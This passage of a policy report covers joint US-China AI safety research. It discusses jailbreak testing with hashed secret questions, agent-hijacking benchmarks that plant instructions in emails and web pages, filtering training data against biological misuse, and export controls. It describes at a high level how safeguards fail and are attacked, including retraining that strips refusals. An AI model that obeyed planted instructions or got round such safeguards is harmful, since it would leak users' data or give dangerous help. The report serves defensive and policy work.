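Chinese specialists would not have found the technical criticism very surprising, because CAICT has published similar results. In 2025 it tested 15 Chinese coding models and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards. Huawei and Zhejiang University have also made a version of R1 that Huawei describes as harder to jailbreak, according to Ticong.

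Weak safeguards are common outside China too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to an American, a Chinese and a European company. A joint report that included both countries' failures would be harder for either government to use as propaganda.

Outside testers who had agreed on their methods beforehand could do useful work between a model's launch and the release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it and four days before the company was due to release the weights. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it did safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

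### A joint test with secret questions

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to compare how well their countries' models resist jailbreaks. Neither wants to share its test questions in advance, because developers could train on them, and neither will accept the other's scores without checking them.

They could solve much of this with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who has the file can compute it, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, but nobody can practically work out the file from the hash alone. The test could go like this:

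1. The institutes agree on the subject, the scoring rules and the settings, including how many attempts each model gets.
2. Each writes 1,000 questions, adds a long random string to each one so that nobody can guess the wording, and publishes a hash of each. Neither can now change a question without the other noticing.
3. Each runs its questions on its own country's models and publishes the scores, along with hashes of the recorded answers.
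4. Each then picks 60 of the other's questions at random, receives them with the answers, checks the hashes, and runs the questions again on the same models.

The other 940 questions stay secret for the next round.

The formula for spot-checking a training run, 1 − (1 − p)^k, works here too, with *p* as the share of false results and *k* as the number of re-runs. Sixty re-runs would again catch at least one false result about 95% of the time if 5% of results are false, but only about 45% of the time if 1% are. At 1%, the institute would need about 300 re-runs to reach 95%.

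These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The choice of questions is random, and nobody can predict it.** The institutes could use numbers from a public lottery drawn after they publish their results.
- **Both institutes run the same model.** They can confirm this for an open-weight model by comparing hashes of the weights. For a closed model they have to trust its owner.
- **Re-running a false result always exposes it.** If it does so only half the time, 60 checks catch a 5% fraud about 78% of the time.
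- **Honest results always repeat.** In practice, models often give different answers to the same question. If 2% of honest results change by chance, 60 checks of a completely honest institute will turn up at least one mismatch about 70% of the time.

Because of the last problem, a single mismatch can't prove cheating. But in 300 checks, an honest institute would have about 6 mismatches, while one that had faked 5% of its results would have about 21, a difference that would be hard to explain by chance.

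Even a perfect check would not catch a test that was too easy. An institute that wanted its country's models to look safe could use only weak jailbreaks, and all its results would still be reproducible. The institutes could make this harder by running each other's questions in a later round.

The re-runs would also be much easier for American testers than for Chinese ones. An American tester can download GLM-5.2 and run it as often as they like. A Chinese tester would need Anthropic's consent to check 60 of Claude's answers, and Anthropic restricts the use of its models in China. The Americans would end up checking the Chinese results while asking the Chinese to accept theirs unchecked. ByteDance's and Alibaba's closed models would create the same problem for American testers.

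The simplest solution is to start with open-weight models from both countries. There is at least one American candidate, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI included in its DeepSeek comparison. For closed models, an institute in a third country such as Singapore could rerun the tests if the models' owners trusted it.

### Which tests to share first

Agent hijacking looks like the best place to start, because both governments already worry about it. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China, leak its users' data. CAISI's private hijacking benchmark tests for much the same problem by planting instructions in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. Hijacking has little to do with politics or weapons, which would also make it a good first candidate for mutual recognition.

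The partners could share the made-up office and the attacks that are already public. They should withhold the attacks that CAISI's automated system develops against a particular model, because criminals could use them on real customers.

Researchers could also fairly safely share tests of whether results repeat, whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and whether it is honest. They could do the same with a set of matching questions in Chinese and English. A model might refuse a request in one language and answer it in the other, and a bilingual team would be well placed to check for this.

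Cyberattack tests need more care, but some are public, including ExploitBench and PACEbench, which comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions. PACEbench tested seven models, and none could get past real defences such as web application firewalls. The two sides could compare scores on public benchmarks like these without sharing the prompts and tools that raise the scores. CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with other federal agencies, and sharing those could reveal what American officials fear most and what American models can do. Tests on dangerous biology carry similar risks.

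Joint tests of unreleased models would probably reveal too much for either the United States or China to accept. This is a serious limitation, because UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. American and Chinese testers could agree on how to look for those risks, but each side would have to test its own unreleased models.

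## Safeguards against biological misuse

A contagious disease that a terrorist released in Chicago could reach Shanghai within days. Neither the United States nor China could reliably keep it out or easily deter an attacker with no country to retaliate against. Preventing biological misuse is therefore probably the clearest interest the two countries share in AI safety. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, helped commission a YouGov poll on cooperation with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism. According to NTI, nearly 80% of registered voters said such cooperation was in the interest of US national security.

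Chinese and American experts already discuss the subject. In February 2026 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held separate dialogues in Munich with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Misuse of AI by non-state groups was an important topic at both, according to a collection of six essays that the Tsinghua centre published in March. The last essay is about whether China and the United States can contain the risk.

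But biology is also one of the hardest subjects to study together. To test whether a safeguard blocks dangerous help, a team has to know what dangerous help looks like, and that knowledge would also help an attacker. Each government might also learn which diseases the other fears most and where its defences are weak. Even peaceful research can produce knowledge that could be misused. Semafor's *Scientists unveil new AI-made viruses* (2026) describes viruses whose whole genomes came from an AI model trained on DNA. They are harmless to humans, but someone could use the same ability to design a deadly pathogen.

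### Growing official concern in China

Chinese officials have become more specific about AI and biology since 2025. That September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that countries should cooperate to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released the same month, expects new ethical risks in biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to get, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The framework also warns about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

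Two months later, the government's white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Its section on biological weapons did not mention AI. *AI Safety in China #24* suggests that the government may have mentioned chemicals to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals that it had hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that Beijing was unconcerned about biology.

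By late 2026, Chinese officials and companies were warning about AI's biological risks. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI and biology, as well as loss of control. In October, Li Chijiang, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, told the UN that combining AI with biological and chemical technologies was "lowering the barrier to entry for terrorist attacks", according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). Weeks later, a report for the World Internet Conference, which Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba helped draft, warned that AI's growing ability to design pathogens could threaten public health.

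None of these officials offered to do research with Americans. Chinese scholars have gone a little further. Xiao Xi of Jilin University worries that terrorists could use models stripped of their safety training, and she wants stronger cooperation through the UN. She points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, has no legally binding way to check compliance. *AI Safety in China #24* suggests this is possible common ground, because President Trump and a senior State Department official had both recently supported using AI to verify compliance with the treaty.

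### Filtering the training data

The scientists who met in London for IDAIS in April 2026 set out a detailed list of biological safeguards. According to the statement published by Tsinghua University, in two years the best models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. The signatories called current safeguards inside models "fragile and routinely bypassed", especially in open-weight models.

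For those models, they recommended filtering the pre-training data, the huge collection of text a model first learns from. A program called a classifier checks each document and removes those it flags as dangerous, so the model never learns from them. Further training can remove a model's refusals, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding it and teaching it to the model.

The London signatories expected filtering to slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not to stop it permanently, so they also wanted governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* gives the example of Evo, a model trained on DNA. Its developers left harmful viral data out of the training set, but users were able to add the data back through further training.

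Filtering can also remove a lot of useful science. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents and wrongly discards 0.1% of the others would remove 9,900 dangerous documents, miss 100, and discard about a million harmless ones. Many of those harmless documents would probably be ordinary biology papers, and a company that wants to sell its model to drug developers would not want to lose them.

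Joint research could help with both problems. A bilingual team could check whether a filter that works in English catches the same material in Chinese. It could also measure how long the protection lasts with the kind of retraining test that would suit Moonshot's hacking filter, but remove a harmless subject instead, such as an obscure branch of plant science. Nobody would have to handle anything dangerous, though the results might not carry over perfectly to pathogens.

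The partners would need to keep the list of discarded documents private, because an attacker could use it to find dangerous papers. The trained classifier is also sensitive, since it could be used the same way. The signatories wanted developers to release open-source filters, so the partners could publish the code and the plant-science results while each developer trained its own classifier on private examples.

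Chinese researchers have also tried to protect open-weight models after pre-training, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. A team from Peking University and Tsinghua tried to erase harmful knowledge from a model's internal activity in a way that retraining could not reverse. One test used a standard set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and the method did better on it than alternatives. Researchers at South China University of Technology trained models to answer harmful questions with something harmless and irrelevant. An attacker who then retrains the model to be harmful also damages its general ability to follow instructions. American teams could test both methods on open-weight models without access to company secrets, and would probably learn more by trying hard to break them than by only repeating the original tests.

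### Refusals, protein models and verified access

The signatories also wanted better refusal training, in which developers give a model many requests and reward it for refusing the dangerous ones and answering the rest. As with hacking, an honest researcher and an attacker can ask similar questions. An American and a Chinese team could write a large set of legitimate biology questions in both languages and measure how often models refuse them. They could safely publish that set, but they should keep the dangerous questions private, along with any tricks that get past the refusals.

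Refusal training suits chatbots better than protein models, which learn from known protein sequences and generate new ones. A request to a protein model may contain no words that reveal what the user wants. Researchers at Zhejiang University therefore built a database linking harmful and safe proteins by their biological properties and used it to train three models to avoid harmful designs. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the models became safer and remained useful.

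The same newsletter describes SafeProtein, a study by researchers at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton. SafeProtein tested whether protein models would reproduce harmful proteins, using 429 experimentally confirmed toxins and viral proteins. Attacks on the models succeeded up to 70% of the time, despite safety filters. The success rate shows how weak the safeguards are, but not how likely a biological attack is, because a protein design on a computer is still far from being a weapon.

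SafeProtein is a clear example of joint US-Chinese research on AI safeguards. The universities involved did not need a summit agreement or access to an unreleased model to do it.

Verified access limits the most dangerous abilities to people whose identity and institution the developer has checked. The London signatories wanted these limits kept until wider defences improve. They also wanted developers to monitor use with classifiers that can tell legitimate work from malicious. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes services that let people use a biological model while hiding its weights and data. These services depend on the developer keeping control of the model, so they can't protect models with open weights.

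Joint research seems to have less to add here. The partners could test monitoring classifiers on invented users, or agree on what evidence shows that a laboratory is legitimate. But a company would not want to share its customers' identities or the exact signs that trigger an investigation. American companies also restrict the use of their models in China, so a reputable Chinese vaccine laboratory might not be allowed to become a trusted user even if it helped write the rules for such users.

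### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more successful people are at a task with an AI system than without it. A researcher might measure it by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model. The London signatories wanted leading countries to build domestic capacity to measure uplift for both experts and novices. They also proposed levels of oversight like laboratory biosafety levels, with authorities getting early access to the most worrying models.

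Studies of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work need many participants. Suppose 20% of novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise using only the internet, and an AI model raises this to 30%. A study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few laboratories can supervise 580 novices. An American and a Chinese university could each recruit half and run the same exercise, as hospitals do when they share a large drug trial. They would also find out whether the model helps people differently in English and Chinese.

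The exercise would have to be safe to publish. Researchers should keep private any tests built around the hardest steps in making a weapon, and any results that show exactly where a model helps most. Each government would probably want to run those tests itself, which may be why the London statement calls for domestic capacity.

### Screening DNA orders

The signatories took a much more international approach to DNA synthesis. Screening requires companies that make genetic material to order to check each order against sequences of concern and confirm that the customer is legitimate before shipping. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* also asks them to keep records so investigators can trace a threat that gets through. The London signatories wanted governments to coordinate immediately on comprehensive, mandatory screening. Otherwise,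 an attacker turned away by an American company could try a less careful supplier abroad.

The United States does not yet require all suppliers to screen, according to the Belfer Center. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in February 2026 to make screening mandatory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

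China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register certain controlled equipment and biological agents so that the authorities can trace them, and bars individuals from buying or keeping them. The law does not itself require DNA companies to compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences, though ministries could add that duty through regulations.

CSIS warns that list-based screening will probably miss future AI-designed sequences, because these could be dangerous without closely resembling anything on the list. American and Chinese researchers could build a shared test from harmless sequences and use it to compare how well different screening programs recognise altered versions. They would have to protect the list of dangerous sequences, any sequences that screening missed, and customers' orders, which may contain trade secrets.

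Cryptography can protect some of the information used in DNA screening. *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis* (Baum et al., 2024) describes SecureDNA, which compares an order with a database of hazards without showing the order to the people who run the database or the hazards to the DNA company. The team included Andrew Yao and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, and tested the system on DNA orders from American, European and Chinese suppliers. Supporters of joint research hope for projects like this, because the partners built a tool that doesn't require either country to trust the other with its secrets.

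### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

American and Chinese institutions have also written biosecurity rules together. China began promoting a code of conduct for biologists at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2015 and submitted a draft with Pakistan the next year, but the treaty's members did not adopt it. Tianjin University's biosafety centre later developed the idea with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Scientists from about 20 countries contributed, and the partners finished the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists in July 2021.

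The ten guidelines cover subjects such as ethics, law, training, research management, publication and international cooperation. They are voluntary, and universities or academies can adapt them into their own codes. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them, and the World Health Organization cited them in its 2022 guidance on responsible life-science research. China wanted the treaty's members to endorse them at a review conference that year, but the final document did not endorse them.

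The guidelines have since become a common reference in discussions of biosecurity, including proposals on AI. It is much harder to say whether they made any laboratory safer. They count as a protocol, the kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues rated least risky. The partners did not need to share pathogens or sensitive data.

The timing is encouraging, though, because the partners finished the text during a bitter dispute between Washington and Beijing over the origins of COVID-19. A Chinese government proposal had stalled, but a similar one from two universities and a group of academies got further. Someone planning joint work on AI safeguards might reasonably let universities lead too.

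### The AIxBio Global Forum

Some of the same institutions now take part in the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI runs to reduce the risks of combining AI and biology. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which came out of the forum, warns that AI could help more people cause harm, make the worst attacks more damaging and weaken existing defences. The signatories include Weiwen Zhang of the Tianjin centre and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre.

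Four of the 43 signatories on the published list came from Chinese organisations. The other three were Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Brian Tse, whose names also appear on other AI safety statements. Anthropic and the American DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience each had an employee on the list, but no Chinese AI developer or DNA company did. The forum therefore had good access to Chinese experts but much less to the Chinese companies that would have to use the safeguards.

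China has a larger role in the forum's newer group on evaluation practice, which NTI and Concordia AI jointly convene. Its participants develop or run biological tests in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the group wants to find out when two test results are comparable. For example, changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score, but testers do not always report the setting. The group plans to write a common reporting template, a classification of tests and a shared research agenda.

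NTI also wants to stop people from reading too much into a test score. It distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of whether its safeguards work, and studies of how much the model helps people. None of these measures biological risk directly. A model might answer difficult questions about viruses without making an attack much more likely, if the attacker would still lack materials, a laboratory or practical skill.

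Under the group's rules, participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a high level. They may not share exact prompts, laboratory protocols, ways around safeguards or weaknesses in particular models. NTI does not publish the membership list, and nobody may attribute remarks to a participant.

These rules also limit what the group can achieve. It may outline a study for organisations to carry out separately, but it won't coordinate biological experiments, so it could not run the 580-person trial. Its work is closer to coordination than to joint research, but it could make joint research easier, because two universities that already report their tests in the same way would have less to argue about when designing a trial.

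### Distrust and dangerous data

The oldest objection to working with China on biology comes from disputes over laboratories and weapons, not AI. American officials have argued that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Chinese officials deny this, and some have pointed instead to a US Army laboratory in Maryland. The State Department has questioned whether China fully ended its biological weapons programme. China complains that the United States has blocked a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention since 2001, and has demanded explanations about American-funded laboratories abroad.

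A scientist who joined a project on dangerous pathogens could face hostile questions in either country. Officials might also suspect that the other side's "defensive" research was really weapons research. The partners could avoid much of this by working on filters, screening software and harmless exercises, and by publishing what they did. They could do this work without settling the argument over whether COVID-19 came from a Wuhan laboratory.

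Biologists need data on viruses to make vaccines, but a model trained on some of the same data might help someone make a virus more dangerous. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to protect a small set of the riskiest data much as hospitals protect health records, while leaving most biological data open. The United States and China would find it hard to agree on which data to protect without revealing to each other what they consider most dangerous. Xiao Xi complains that developing countries already struggle to access important biological databases, so new limits could look to Beijing like another American technology control.

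Both countries also restrict access to genetic data, and China controls foreign use of human biological samples. These limits could seriously delay a joint vaccine study. They matter much less for the safeguards in the London statement, because a team can test a chatbot's refusals or a training-data filter without using human samples or genomes.

### What academics and open-weight developers would want

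Academics could start soonest because they can test public models fairly cheaply, recruit students and publish most of the results. SafeProtein suggests that Chinese and American researchers already find such work worth doing together. But academics can publish less as a project gets closer to real weapons, and assistant professors can't easily build careers on secret results. Using harmless substitutes would make the work safer and more attractive to them.

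Companies that release open weights need safeguards against biological misuse more urgently. Vince Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said in autumn 2026 that AI's cyber and biological abilities would reach a point where they could cause real harm. BigGo Finance reports that he urged all Chinese and open-source AI companies to take the risks "very responsibly and seriously", and thought biology might be harder to manage than hacking. He also supported open models, arguing that they can strengthen defences.

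Tencent said it had removed hacking abilities from its Hy4 model, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi. It did not say it had removed biological abilities, but said Hy4 remained far below high-risk thresholds because the model could not turn basic biological knowledge into usable protocols. Tencent promised to publish its safety tests along with the weights. Its assessment would be reassuring if the tests drew out the model's full abilities, which an outside partner could check before the weights became public.

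If Hy4's successors cross a threshold, Tencent will have few options besides filtering the training data, delaying the weights or keeping them closed. A reliable filter would therefore be worth more to Tencent than to a company that sells only closed models. Tencent would also need it early, because repeating a large training run after discovering that the filter missed something would be expensive.

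A company could download a good open-source filter, so offering joint research would give American negotiators little leverage over it. But universities can rarely test filters on as much data as a frontier developer uses, and the London signatories asked for tests at that scale. A developer could run those tests on its own data and share only the error rates. In return, it would learn before an expensive training run whether the filter also removed the biology its pharmaceutical customers wanted.

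## Legal and security limits in the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China generally bans AI safety research with the other, but both restrict some of the models and data that a good project might need, and both make it harder for researchers to travel. Whether a project is legal depends mostly on what crosses the border, who receives it and whether it is already public. A developer that shares only error rates sends very little abroad, which should raise fewer legal concerns.

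### American export controls

Americans need a licence to supply organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The requirement usually applies to all goods, software and technical information covered by the export rules, and officials turn down most applications for many of the listed organisations. But the list restricts only what Americans send, so a Berkeley professor can write a paper with a scientist at a listed institute if she sends him nothing that the rules cover.

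In 2025 the US Commerce Department added two organisations whose leaders had signed IDAIS statements to its Entity List: the AI developer Zhipu in January and the research institute BAAI in March. Tsinghua was not on the list that year, but a careful partner would check again before each project.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, as the trade-law professor Cui Fan recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The US government suspended that rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The year has now ended, so anyone working with a Chinese start-up should check whether the rule applies again.

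US law normally treats showing controlled technical information to a Chinese citizen as an export to China, even if it happens inside the United States. This is known as a deemed export. A laboratory could therefore break export law by presenting such information at its own seminar. Chinese citizens with permanent residence in the United States are exempt.

These rules exempt fundamental research, which includes most university research. The exemption reflects a policy from 1985. Research qualifies if scientists intend to publish the results and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. They can then discuss their findings with foreign colleagues before the paper appears. The export rules don't cover published information either.

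The exemption covers what researchers discover but not secret material that others give them to work with, a gap that matters a lot for AI safety. If OpenAI lent Berkeley an unreleased model on condition of secrecy, the model would not become exempt just because a professor was studying it. OpenAI could check a draft paper for its own trade secrets without affecting the exemption, but a right to veto the findings would probably end it.

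Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has let Americans share certain less sensitive technology with organisations on its Entity List to develop international standards. Engineers from Zhipu and an American company could therefore discuss a common format for test results more freely than an unpublished training method.

### Controls on the models themselves

The United States briefly had a general rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones, as Axios reported in *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold China later used in its own draft. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

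On 12 June 2026, Commerce instead imposed export controls on particular models, blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally lifted the controls. Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available in November, which suggests that most foreigners outside China can use its newest models again.

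Even if the June controls are gone, they show how quickly the rules can change. A control on foreigners' access to a model may also apply to foreigners living in the United States, so a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley could lose access halfway through an experiment. Partners can avoid that risk by using a model whose weights they already have.

### Federal money and bills in Congress

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people who take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from receiving federal research money. The term covers programmes, backed by China or a few other countries, that pay or reward scientists but require them to do things such as secretly pass on intellectual property or hide the arrangement from their employer. Congress exempted most ordinary scholarship, including publishing, attending conferences and joining open research projects with foreigners.

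A Berkeley professor could co-author a paper with Andrew Yao and keep her grant. If Tsinghua also offered her a paid part-time post, she would have to disclose it and have a lawyer read the contract. Researchers in visiting programmes like the ones the IDAIS scientists requested in Beijing would need to take the same precautions, especially if a Chinese ministry paid them.

Since 2011, Congress has also barred NASA and the White House science office from bilateral work with China without special permission, under a provision called the Wolf Amendment. The president's science adviser would therefore need that permission before announcing a joint alignment programme with China.

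Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would have gone much further:

- Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 to ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Congress did not vote on the bill that year.
- The DETERRENT Act would make universities get a waiver from the Education Department before signing contracts with Chinese organisations. The House passed it in March 2025, but the Senate had not done so by the end of the year.
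- The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers with recent ties to certain Chinese institutions, possibly including co-authorship. The House put it in the annual defence bill in September 2025, and negotiators removed it in December after many academics objected.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet.

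Hawley's bill would have ended most of the projects in this report. The SAFE Research Act might have had a larger effect in practice because it covered past work. A young scientist who writes a joint paper today risks having it counted against her if Congress passes a similar law in 2028.

In 2024 Berkeley said it was giving up its stake in the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, a joint engineering school, after investigators for a House committee criticised the venture. The Education Department opened an inquiry into the university's foreign funding the next year. A small joint study by two professors is very different from a jointly owned campus, but Berkeley's administrators would probably be more nervous about such a study now than in 2015.

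### Visas, conferences and the science agreement

Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred from the United States Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which moves technology between civilian and military users. The State Department does not publish a full list of those organisations, so an applicant may not know whether the rule covers her old university.

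Visa policy has also changed abruptly. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Such changes make it hard for a professor to plan a two-year exchange.

Out of caution, scientific organisations have sometimes excluded researchers whom the US government had not told them to exclude. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers because the company was on the US Entity List, then reversed the decision within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced restrictions on submissions from institutions under US sanctions. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the organisers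 soon backed down and said they had gone further than the law required.

The US-China science agreement offers limited support for joint AI safety research. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and the two governments renewed it in December 2024 for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies, and universities can work together without it. It also adds protections for researchers and requires more openness about data. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI. Officials could argue that studying how models fail is basic research, but that argument would have to be accepted before they could use the agreement.

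British universities work under a milder system. In its Trusted Research guidance, the government tells them to check who a partner is, how it might use the results and whether it has military links. A government team advises universities on difficult cases. Many foreign researchers in sensitive technical subjects need security clearance before they get a visa. A British university could host a joint project without being subject to US funding rules, but US export law would still apply to any controlled American technology it received.

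### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. Foreign coverage has sometimes treated it as a single set of export controls, but the ministries did two separate things:

- They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November.
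- They told exporters of those same technologies to register each export with the Commerce Ministry. This duty began at once and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect.

China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 2 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. So for now, a Chinese developer has to register before exporting a technology listed in the draft but does not need a licence under it.

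An exporter must register if it transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, or if the technology's owner comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal. Exporters must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

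Registration seems to have been quick for at least two companies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for the open release and overseas licensing of their models by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A university laboratory might take longer, since both companies are prominent and have good lawyers.

### Which models the draft would restrict

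The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Yuyuantantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gives the same three figures.

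These tests can give different results for the same model. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters used for each token (a short piece of text), multiplied by the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 60 billion of them per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly a seventh of the compute limit, but the model would still exceed the parameter limit.

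Rong says Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test is the hardest to apply, because rankings differ on which models are in the top ten and a model can drop out during a study.

The draft would exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that want to release technology openly in future would get an automatic licence, as Caixin reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The controls would therefore apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not to Kimi K3's published weights.

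The October draft is less strict than the limits on foreign downloads of model weights that officials had discussed with developers in the summer, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The draft would not restrict those downloads, which would help joint research on open models.

Using a Chinese model through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting its technology. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count. A Chinese company that put the model on its own cloud abroad, where it kept more control, could get an automatic licence.

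The ministry would also give automatic licences for joint research that uses overseas resources and for work on international standards. These two provisions could cover much of what supporters of joint safety research want. The work would still require a licence, however, and the ministry has not yet explained in detail what "joint research using overseas resources" includes.

Members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with exports for training, technology sharing and rule-making. The United States is not a member, so a Chinese laboratory might find it easier to share a restricted tool with a partner in a member country than with an American one.

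### Agents, hacking and germs

Some of the draft would directly affect safety research, because it covers a few of the abilities that safety researchers most want to test. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. A Chinese team could publish an ordinary hacking benchmark, but it would need advice before sending Americans the system that made its model score well.

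The draft sets separate thresholds for AI agents. Rong reports that it would restrict planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of those steps. It would also cover systems that coordinate at least 60 agents or use at least 200 outside tools, if they meet further performance requirements. Researchers who study how agents hijack or mislead each other may want systems with about 60 agents. They could work with 20 instead, or use agent software that is already public.

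The draft would completely ban a few exports, according to Yuyuantantian. These include models of any size trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category under its data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Models trained on "important data", one level down, would need a licence.

In biology, the ministries want to prohibit exports of technology for genetically modifying dangerous microbes or enhancing them by repeatedly growing them in selected conditions, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Few people would want American and Chinese laboratories to exchange those techniques anyway. A joint test of filters that remove plant science from training data would fall well outside the proposed ban.

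The ministry presents these restrictions as protection against misuse and loss of control, but the draft also covers solar panels and chip design, which have little to do with either. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Cui told Global Times the catalogue would help keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". The safety and commercial motives are probably both real, and a project that lets foreigners study an unreleased model could conflict with China's commercial interests even if it improved safety.

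### Data, genetic material and travel

Since March 2024, China has allowed researchers to send data from academic cooperation out of the country without a special procedure, provided it includes neither personal information nor "important data". An organisation can also usually send non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without one. It needs a government security assessment to send such information about more than a million people a year, or sensitive information about more than 10,000.

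These numbers matter for research on how people use models, because a million users' conversations with a chatbot are harder to send abroad than a set of test questions. Researchers who study misuse could invent conversations, or have the Chinese company analyse real ones and share only the totals.

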